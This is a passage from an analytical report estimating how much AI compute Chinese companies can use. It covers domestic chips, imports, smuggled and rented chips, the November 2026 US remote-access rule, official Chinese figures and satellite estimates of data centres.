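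Software explains part of the shortfall. According to Blablová and Rahman, Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented. Good software can matter more than a new generation of chips. In one test that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia rack produced almost five times as much text with one inference program as with another.

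Chinese AI chips have a mixed record on reliability. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia. But in 2026 the delivery company Meituan said it had trained a large model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without once having to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

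Cunningham checked whether Meituan's account was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion of its weights for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the run needed:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which suggests they were similar to the 910B. At 30 percent of that chip's rated speed, 50,000 of them would finish the training run in about 21 days without interruptions. Cunningham estimates 33 days after allowing for time lost to failures. So the claim is credible, and it is the best evidence yet that Chinese chips can handle a large training run. But Meituan hasn't published how long the run took or how often machines failed, and the model is well behind the leading ones. At the H100e rate for a 910B, the cluster is equivalent to only about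 17,000 H100s.

Inference is easier because separate groups of chips can each serve their own users. According to a transcript leaked from a meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent ones. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for inference and estimates that this many chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's paying customers. The 950DT also uses about as much energy per token as the GB300.

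Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent therefore planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. CNA, citing The Information, reported that officials in Beijing told companies in July 2026 that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and should run their models on Chinese chips where possible.

### What China is adding in 2026

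When Trump announced the H200 sales, analysts expected imports to dominate China's new supply. CFR, the Council on Foreign Relations, considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, more compute than China could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029. By November only a small fraction of that had reached the mainland. A rough tally for the year now looks like this:

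| Source | H100e added in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 880,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Other Chinese designers | 220,000 | Assumes Huawei makes 80 percent of Chinese AI compute |
| H200s on the mainland | 50,000–200,000 | Press reports of deliveries and approvals |
| Smuggled chips | 300,000–500,000 | Assumes the same amount as in 2025 |

This comes to between 1.4 and 1.8 million H100e, which would nearly double the compute inside China in a year. The world added about 12 million H100e in the first half of 2026, and at the usual rate of growth it would add about 30 million in the full year. China's share of the new compute would then be around 5 percent, or 7 percent if Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong before the end of December.

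The smuggling figure is the most doubtful. Arrests have disrupted several large operations, which should reduce the flow, but the incentive to smuggle has grown. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier. That price suggests supply from all sources has fallen well short of demand.

China's additions look larger when measured for inference. An Ascend 950DT has half the arithmetic speed of an H100 but about 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 1.15 million H100s, which raises them from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's output to a little over 5 percent. Half of the chips are 950PRs, whose slower memory limits the increase. For training, Cunningham's ratios would lower the percentage to about 2 or less, which is less than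 half the inference figure.

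## Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the total they can use

The count of 1.8 million H100e inside China excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Export controls stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips, such as the B200, to Chinese buyers, but until November 2026 the United States did little to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in Malaysia or Japan. In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that these companies rented about 1 million H100e abroad, which would bring the total they can use to about 2.8 million.

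### How the renting works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, used to treat computing power as a service. It advised that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore send its code and data to a server in Malaysia, run a job there and download the result without anyone exporting a chip to China. In October 2023 the bureau restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule wasn't explicit about whether this included renting.

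The simplest arrangement is a cloud contract for a fixed number of chips. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide about 37,500 H100e of computing power, almost as much as all the A800s that Nvidia sold to China.

Other customers reserve capacity in new data centres before they open. The Carnegie Endowment reports that much of the computing power under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese companies on contracts of five to seven years. Most of the large sites are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk's November article says three of the Johor sites have about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The data-centre company DayOne runs two of the three, and the other belongs to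 Bridge Data Centres. Most of the remaining compute is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, or about 80 percent of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year.

Data center operators rarely name their tenants. DayOne, for example, gets 69 percent of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance.

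### Where the estimate of 1 million comes from

ChinaTalk's April estimate of 1,026,000 H100e is the median of a Monte Carlo simulation, with a 90 percent range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Epoch AI uses the same method of repeated random draws for chip sales. The analyst gave each known project a range of possible sizes, which was narrow where a chip count was public, as for the Chinese company INF Tech, and widest for the ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor. The analyst used tender documents and other reports to set ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia. The analyst then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals.

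That last factor is a guess, much like the detection rate in the smuggling estimates, with little to check it against. A B200 that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia appears in Nvidia's accounts as a sale to a cloud company and in customs records as an import to Malaysia. Only the cloud company knows who uses it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. In its view, outsiders know even less about the smaller specialist providers, known as neoclouds.

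King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e, based on reported deals, and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies with no cloud business leaves about 16 million, and subtracting what the leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. A closer look at Nvidia's unnamed customers reduces the amount available to rent to about 9 million.

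The upper bound isn't a realistic estimate of Chinese use, because Chinese companies would have to rent every one of those chips. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's later figures suggest a similar number. In November it estimated that large clusters held about 1.2 million H100e of rented compute. Subtracting the 700,000 added in Johor and Batam since January leaves 500,000 at the start of the year, or perhaps 700,000 by April. Including small clusters and sites that Epoch AI doesn't track would raise these figures, but the April median still looks somewhat high for its date.

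### Whether rented chips can train large models

Latency, the delay in sending data over a long distance, probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using chips rented abroad for large-scale training. ChinaTalk wrote in April that it probably did, but one of its readers disagreed. Chips constantly exchange results during training, but over the network inside the data centre. The connection to China only has to carry the training data, the engineers' commands and the finished weights, and a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't affect any of these much. The reader suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Those restrictions would matter more for a model trained on customer records than for one trained on public web pages.

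Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the consultant Paul Triolo names Alibaba and Moonshot as the developers that rely more heavily on overseas data centres. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that Blackwell chips were used for six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented those chips or bought them from smugglers.

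By November ChinaTalk had changed its view. It now estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of all China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because they are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

### The licensing rule of 19 November 2026

The United States has since moved to close this route. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is speed multiplied by bits. The bureau uses the same measure for H200 licences. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. Tencent's contract in Japan is about 45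 times the limit.

The bureau adds up data centres that share work over a network, so splitting the chips between buildings doesn't lower the total. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows they are Chinese unless the supplier can settle the doubt.

The rule can also shrink the existing pool of rented chips. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Lin gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. The bureau will decide case by case. It hasn't stated what factors it will consider, according to ChinaTalk.

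The bureau also maintains that its 2023 rule already banned these rentals when a Chinese company is a data centre's main user. Cloud companies that relied on the earlier guidance may therefore have broken the law without knowing it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports that Nvidia now requires its partners to provide 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese clients, which would keep Chinese companies from being the main users.

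ChinaTalk modelled how long the rule would delay Chinese companies in reaching a given amount of compute in large clusters. Every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule blocks adds a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. Blocking half of the rented compute would set China's compute growth back by five or six months, though the delay in the quality of its AI models might not be the same.

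The rule has large gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ByteDance could claim that exemption for some of its chips in Johor, and the bureau would have to verify how those chips were used. The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. An analyst in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* suggests that middlemen may be able to lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

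Even so, Chinese companies had begun to lose capacity before the rule took effect. ChinaTalk reports that in early November, after American officials raised concerns, Oracle called off a deal to rent Tencent 100,000 chips for five years. The bureau also returned applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. Those chips would have roughly doubled China's rented compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow down.

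The licence applications may be the most useful part of the rule for counting China's compute. ChinaTalk reports that the bureau expects about a hundred more of them a year. They will give the government records of who rents what, which the cloud companies have so far not shared. Such filings are normally confidential, however.

### Adding up the supply

ChinaTalk's April total is a simple sum of medians:

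460,000 legal imports + 904,000 Chinese-designed + 452,000 smuggled + 1,026,000 rented ≈ 2.8 million H100e

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, which matches the sums of the four ranges' low ends (1.75 million) and high ends (4.8 million). If the four errors are independent, that range is too wide, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once. Combining the errors in the standard way, by adding their squares and taking the square root, gives roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the ranges for smuggled and rented chips depend on guesses about what nobody has detected, so the wider range may better reflect the uncertainty.

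Analysts could also put chips in the wrong category. For example, a server that Megaspeed bought for Malaysia counts as rented if a Chinese company uses it there, and as smuggled if Megaspeed has sent it on to China. The total is the same either way, unless an analyst counts the server in both categories.

### Working backwards from demand

A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need for all the AI work it does. The two didn't compare numbers until both had finished, and Corvino's estimate also came to 2.8 million H100e. The calculation has five steps:

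1. Serving users takes the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Business customers account for 50,000 of these, on the assumption that Chinese companies use about 40 percent as much AI as American ones.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 percent of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them.
3. Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. The starting point is the 2.8 million hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, which Corvino raises by half because Chinese developers have reasons to understate their compute. If a training chip runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, it provides 2,336 hours, so China needs 128,000 of them.
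4. Together that makes about 558,000 H100e, the fewest chips that could do the work.
5. Only about 20 percent of all China's chips are running at any moment, because others are in transit, in new clusters, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20 percent gives 2.8 million.

The last step divides the previous result by 20 percent, which multiplies it by five. The 20 percent figure comes from conversations and from the range other people have proposed. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 5.6 million (at 10 percent) and 1.9 million (at 30 percent).

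No other input matters nearly as much. Corvino estimates, for instance, that serving 300 million casual users who each generate 1,000 tokens a day takes only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate used elsewhere in the same article, 800,000 tokens per chip per hour, it would take almost 16,000. Corvino may have assumed that casual users get smaller, cheaper models. But even if the higher number is right, it adds only about 130,000 H100e to the final total, slightly less than changing the 20 percent to 19 would.

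The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Steps 2 and 3 already add chips to allow for quiet periods and for gaps between training runs. Step 5 then divides by the share of chips that are running, which allows for the same idle time again. If 20 percent really is the share running at a given moment, the number to divide is the number of running chips. That is 237,000 for serving users plus an average of 34,000 for training, or 271,000 in all. The results are about half as large:

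| Share of all chips running | Corvino's total (H100e) | Total without double counting (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The match between the supply and demand estimates is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million, because equally defensible utilisation rates could have given demand estimates anywhere from about 1 million to more than 5 million. The demand estimate does make a total as high as 20 million look very unlikely. The supply count has more evidence behind it, even though it includes guesses about smuggling and renting.

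### The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress published a much higher total. According to ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, the institute estimates that China can use 4.6 million H100e now and will have 8.8 million in 2027. Like ChinaTalk's estimate, this one covers Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services.

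Most of the difference between 2.8 and 4.6 million is probably growth, because the sales data behind ChinaTalk's April count mostly ends in 2025. The previous section's tally of 2026 supply was 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e for the full year, so China would have added roughly 1.1 to 1.4 million by the end of September. Together with the 1.8 million already in the country and the 1 to 1.2 million rented abroad, that makes 3.9 to 4.4 million. The institute's 4.6 million is a little higher, but the gap is well within the uncertainty about smuggling. Hindustan Times reports that the institute attributes a fifth of China's supply to smuggled chips, which would be about 900,000 H100e, twice ChinaTalk's April median.

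ChinaTalk's November figures imply an even larger total of about 6 million H100e, based on a rented pool of about 1.2 million that makes up a fifth of China's compute. This total is very sensitive to rounding: if the rented share were a quarter, it would be only 4.8 million. The institute's estimate of rented compute is similar, at about 1 million. The two groups now roughly agree on how much China rents, which used to be the least certain part, so any real disagreement is about the chips inside the country.

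The institute made its forecast before the November rule. It expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, accounting for 1.8 million of China's total gain of 4.2 million. If the rule held rented compute at its present level and nothing else changed, China would have about 7 million H100e by then instead of 8.8 million.

ServerNews also reports that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training as China. This ratio must come from a narrower measure of training capacity, because the ratio of total stocks would be only about six. If sales kept growing at their usual rate, the world had about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. The United States, with 72 percent of that, would have about 29 million, six times the institute's figure for China.

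### Why China's share can be 5, 10, 13 or 15 percent

These four shares of the world's AI compute can all be roughly right, because they measure different things at different times:

| China's share | What it counts | Chips rented abroad | Smuggled chips | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies own (Epoch AI) | No | No | End of 2025 |
| About 10% | Compute supplied since 2022 that ended up in China (Epoch AI) | No | Probably some | June 2026 |
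| 13–14% | All the chips that Chinese companies can use (ChinaTalk) | Yes | Yes | April 2026 |
| 15% | Large clusters in China that researchers found in public sources (Pilz and colleagues) | No | Only in clusters they found | March 2025 |

ChinaTalk's numbers show how the first three figures are related. Legal imports and Huawei's chips make up 5.8 percent of the world total of 20 million H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for the owned share. Smaller Chinese designers add 1 percentage point and smuggled chips add 2.3, bringing the share inside China to about 9 percent, close to the estimate from customs and production data. Rented chips add another 5.1 points, for a total of 14 percent, which ChinaTalk describes as about an eighth, or 13 percent.

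The 15 percent is close to ChinaTalk's total only by coincidence. It excludes rented chips, and it would be about 11 percent if measured in H100e, the unit of the other three figures. That is easier to reconcile with the 9 or 10 percent in the later counts, especially since China's share was probably falling.

The share of the world's AI compute that Chinese companies can use may also have fallen. The amount they can use grew by more than half between ChinaTalk's count and the Institute for Progress's, but the world's stock roughly doubled, from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to about 40 million. On those figures, their share was about 12 percent in October 2026.

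## Checking the estimates against official Chinese figures and satellite images

The Chinese government reports that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflops is 10¹⁵ operations per second), equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, but it gives little explanation of the figure. ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China came to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s. Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre's chips can draw, and from that how many chips it has. These estimates are detailed but cover only a few sites.

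### What "intelligent computing power" covers

Chinese statistics classify computing power by the type of machine. General computing power comes from ordinary servers, supercomputing power from scientific machines, and intelligent computing power (智能算力) from AI chips. Local governments plan for each type separately. 郑 and 牟 describe in *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* how Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, intends to build all three, along with quantum and satellite computing.

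The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration, which the government set up in 2023 to coordinate data infrastructure, both publish the national total, and their figures agree. The ministry gave 1,882 exaflops for the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported an official total of 1.88 million petaflops for the same date, which is the same amount after rounding. This isn't much of a check, because the two agencies may well use the same underlying data.

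The primary source for the 1.59 million figure is the National Data Administration's *Digital China Development Report (2025)*, published in full on 8 June 2026. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026), a summary for the Xinhua news agency, gives the precision as 16-bit. The figure had already appeared in a speech from 23 March on the administration's website. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's April count linked to the speech and asked whether the figure changed the estimate.

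| Date | Official total (petaflops, 16-bit) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788,000 | 0.8 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590,000 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880,000 | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450,000 | 2.5 million |

The June figure comes from Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers*. The July figure is less certain because it comes from *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, published by the small technology site 0dev.

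### Converting the total into chips

Using the H100's 16-bit rating, the conversion is:

1.59 × 10²¹ ÷ 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 million H100s

It is fair to compare this with ChinaTalk's 1.8 million H100e, although H100e normally refers to 8-bit speed. ChinaTalk treats the main Nvidia and Huawei models as twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, as the H100 is, so each of those chips equals the same fraction of an H100 at either precision.

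The official total is about 11 percent lower than ChinaTalk's. A small gap in this direction makes sense, because ChinaTalk includes chips that have burned out, and owners of smuggled chips may not report them. Without smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's count would be 1.36 million H100e, so the official total lies between its counts with and without them. The official total is 8 percent of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and ChinaTalk's is 9 percent.

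All this depends on the 16-bit label being right. The table shows how many H100s the same 1.59 million petaflops would represent under other readings:

| If the total is in | H100 rating (trillion operations per second) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 24 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.6 million |
| 8-bit, or 16-bit with sparsity | 1,980 | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,960 | 0.4 million |

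Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero. It doubles the rated speed, but most AI work doesn't benefit from it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that Nvidia normally advertises the doubled speed. A Chinese operator who copied that figure from a data sheet would report twice the compute given by the usual 16-bit rating.

Something like this may have happened with a data centre in Xinjiang. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, officials put its capacity at 24,000 petaflops, which is said to equal about 12,000 H100s. At the ordinary 16-bit rating, reaching that speed would take about 24,000 H100s. Either the officials used 8-bit or sparse ratings, or whoever made the conversion did. If every operator in China had inflated its figure in the same way, the national total would be 0.8 million H100s, or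 4 percent of the world's compute.

The 32-bit reading is impossible, since it would give China more AI compute than the whole world had. But some official figures use 32-bit precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of China's data-centre programme, gives a national target of 300 exaflops in 32-bit for 2025. The 1,590 exaflops reported for the end of that year is about five times the target, but the two figures aren't comparable, because they differ in precision and the target was for national computing capacity in general.

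Provincial figures may have the same problem. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the province's intelligent computing power at 65.51 exaflops at the end of 2025. That is 4 percent of the national total, which is surprisingly little for a province that ranks its computing power among the country's highest. This could be because Jiangsu uses a higher precision than the National Data Administration.

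### The "6,000 times" headline

According to an April 2026 news headline, China's computing power could be "6,000 times" higher than estimated. The number comes from comparing China's AI compute with the speed of its machines on the Top500 supercomputer list. Dividing the official figure of 1.59 million petaflops by 6,000 gives 265 petaflops, a plausible combined score for the few dozen ageing Chinese systems still on the list.

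The comparison sets 64-bit scores against a 16-bit total, which might explain a factor of roughly ten of the gap, judging by El Capitan's results. The Top500 also leaves out nearly all of China's AI data centres, which explains most of the remaining factor of 600.

LineShine, a 2,198-petaflop system, joined the Top500 list two months later. Including it would reduce "6,000 times" to about 650 times, even though China's AI compute hadn't shrunk. The official total also didn't disprove any serious estimate, because neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk uses Top500 scores to measure China's AI compute.

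### Did the total really double in six months?

The official total rose by about 800,000 petaflops in the second half of 2025, equivalent to 810,000 H100s. That increase is hard to reconcile with the supply of chips, because Huawei and smugglers, the two largest sources that year, together supplied the equivalent of about 840,000 H100s in the whole year. Operators had probably installed some of the added capacity earlier and reported it late. The year-end total was also 53 percent above IDC's forecast of 1,037 exaflops, according to 谷.

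The growth in 2026 is easier to believe because it is consistent with the earlier tally of new supply. From December to July, the total rose by the equivalent of 870,000 H100s. The tally of 1.4 to 1.8 million H100e for the full year works out to 0.8 to 1.05 million over seven months.

The June 2025 total is the closest official figure to the date of the 15 percent estimate. Going by Epoch AI's growth rate, the world had about 12.6 million H100e then, so China's 0.8 million was about 6 percent. If half of the later jump was late reporting, the true share was over 9 percent, still well below 15.

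### Unfinished, double-counted and idle capacity

The National Data Administration's summary describes server racks as "in use" but gives only the "scale" of intelligent computing power. The total may therefore include machines that operators have bought or installed but not yet switched on. It may also count some chips twice, because if Alibaba, for example, puts its own chips in a China Telecom data centre, both companies could report them.

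Direct monitoring could reduce these problems, but it covers only part of the total. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (高, 2025) reported that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of December 2025, or 54 percent of the official total. By the end of March the platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops, or about 73 percent, according to CGTN. If 0dev's figures are right, the proportion had fallen to 59 percent by July because the total grew faster than the platform. The March figure is equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. Monitoring therefore provides better evidence for most of the total than adding up announcements would, although connecting a data centre to the platform doesn't prove that all its chips are working.

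In December the platform could assign 96,000 petaflops to users, about 6 percent of the national total. The other 94 percent was not necessarily idle or unusable, because companies such as ByteDance don't need a government platform to allocate work to their own chips.

There is good evidence that some Chinese capacity is idle, but little on how much. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from a Chinese state research academy, finds that the workload varies widely between AI computing centres. It is particularly critical of centres built by local governments or state-owned investors. 郑 and 牟 list utilisation among the things Hohhot still has to improve. According to Hanso, the government's plan for 2021 to 2023 aimed for only 60 percent utilisation of data-centre racks.

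Counting empty racks inflates an estimate of installed compute, because a rack without servers adds none. Idle chips belong in the estimate, and their owners could start using them at any time. Rack utilisation is therefore a poor guide to how heavily China's chips are used.

The official total also includes many small sites. CAICT considers centres of around 100 petaflops adequate for running models and training small ones. That equals about 100 H100s, a tenth of the minimum size for Epoch AI's list of clusters. 高 reports that China had also built 42 much larger clusters, with at least 10,000 AI chips each. If they average 20,000 chips, they contain 840,000, or about 18 percent of the roughly 4.8 million chips in ChinaTalk's count. A list of large clusters could therefore include all 42 and still miss most of China's chips.

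### From cooling equipment to chips

Satellite images don't depend on operators reporting their capacity honestly. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and modern AI data centres produce so much that they need large cooling units outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure their fans. They then estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, using specifications for hundreds of commercial products. The calculation, as Epoch AI describes it, has two main steps:

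IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

IT power is the power used by servers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The power needed per chip includes a share of the rest of the server and its supporting equipment. The number and type of chips then give the total in H100e.

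The first step worked well for one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow that converts to almost exactly the same capacity. But product specifications suggest that a building's actual capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, although errors have been smaller in practice. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

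Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

### Huawei's Horinger site, building by building

In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot. Construction began in October 2023 in three zones. The western and southern zones later got the dense cooling that AI chips need, and the northern zone didn't. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a running total after each building opens, from which one can work out what each building adds:

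| Building | Status | IT power added | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (west) | Operating by June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (south) | Operating by May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (south) | Operating by August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (west) | Expected in December 2026 | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 (south) | Expected in February 2028 | 135 MW | 37,000 |

The first three buildings come to 170 MW and 81,000 H100e. Work on Building 3 had not started by August.

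The researchers looked for signs of activity to decide when a building had opened. Spinning fans leave coloured smears in satellite images, and working cooling towers can give off visible vapour. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no vapour was visible above them and a crane still stood over the building, so Epoch AI didn't count it. By May the fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

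The compute estimate then takes four steps:

1. The cooling equipment on Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 can support 286 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study.
2. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in the area that are occupied. The result is about 216 MW, of which 170 MW is in the three operating buildings.
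3. At roughly 1,500 watts per chip, including the rest of the server and its supporting equipment, 170 MW is enough for about 112,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 104,700 of them are Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 are older 910Bs.
4. A 910C has about 0.76 of the rated speed of an H100, so the total comes to about 81,000 H100e. (The two 76 percent figures are unrelated.)

Epoch AI compared the 286 MW cooling estimate with the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). Both are within about 20 percent of the cooling estimate, which supports the estimated size of the equipment.

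The occupancy rate has no such support. It applies to the whole Horinger New Area, which has other data centres, and Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier than average. The three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e if all their racks were full, and 64,000 if 60 percent were. The occupancy rate also relies on Chinese reporting, so the satellite method isn't completely independent of that reporting.

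When the study came out, Epoch AI put Horinger's capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists its capacity as 1.112 million H100e and 946 MW as of August. By late November Epoch AI had raised the H100e estimate to 1.475 million, which lowers Horinger's capacity to 5.5 percent of Colossus 2's.

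The gap in power is much smaller than the gap in compute. Horinger's 170 MW was 18 percent of Colossus 2's August power figure. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt because its Nvidia chips are more efficient. China can partly make up for weaker chips by building more power stations and data centres, if Huawei can make enough chips.

### What the images can't show

A satellite can't see which chips are inside a building, and this matters more than any error in measuring fans. Alibaba's data centre in Zhangbei has almost the same power as Horinger but less than half the compute, because Epoch AI assumes that it uses H20s. The table includes the five Chinese sites for which Epoch AI's pages give estimates, with Colossus 2 for comparison:

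| Site | IT power | Assumed chips | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | H20 and three Ascend models | 53,000 | 270 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 MW | Unspecified | 48,000 | 410 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | H20 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | B200, B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

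The estimate for Wuhu shows how much these numbers depend on assumptions about which chips a site uses. On 1 November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) listed the site at 97,000 H100e. Five days later Epoch AI cut this to 53,000, while its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1 percent. It had assumed that all the chips were 910Cs, and now assumed that nearly half were H20s.

The estimate for the largest Chinese site in the table could change just as much. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance as the possible owner of the chips but calls this speculative. If the site used H20s, as Alibaba's is thought to, its 221 MW would provide about 42,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

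When nobody has reported which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of chip sales and ownership. Satellite images therefore don't independently confirm the number of Ascends or H20s in the sales data, though they can confirm that China has built the data centres and cooling for a certain amount of AI hardware.

Satellite images also provide little information about how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) noted snow in some of the fan openings at Zhangbei in December 2025, which suggested that those units were off, since warm air would have melted it. Such evidence helps show whether a building has opened, but not whether its chips are training a model or are switched on and waiting for work.

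Some sites are hard to find. Small data centres get little news coverage and can look like ordinary buildings. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips, and a Chinese company that wanted to avoid attention could build something similar. In the United States, researchers can often fill such gaps with air-quality and building permits, which may not be available elsewhere. Many Chinese substations are also hard to identify because they are inside plain rectangular buildings.

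### How much of China the images cover

Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among the 86 in Epoch's database in September 2026. It attributed the low number to the difficulty of verifying sites from public sources. The five Chinese sites in the table together have about 337,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's total. That is roughly 11 percent of the 3 million or so H100e that were probably in China by the end of September.

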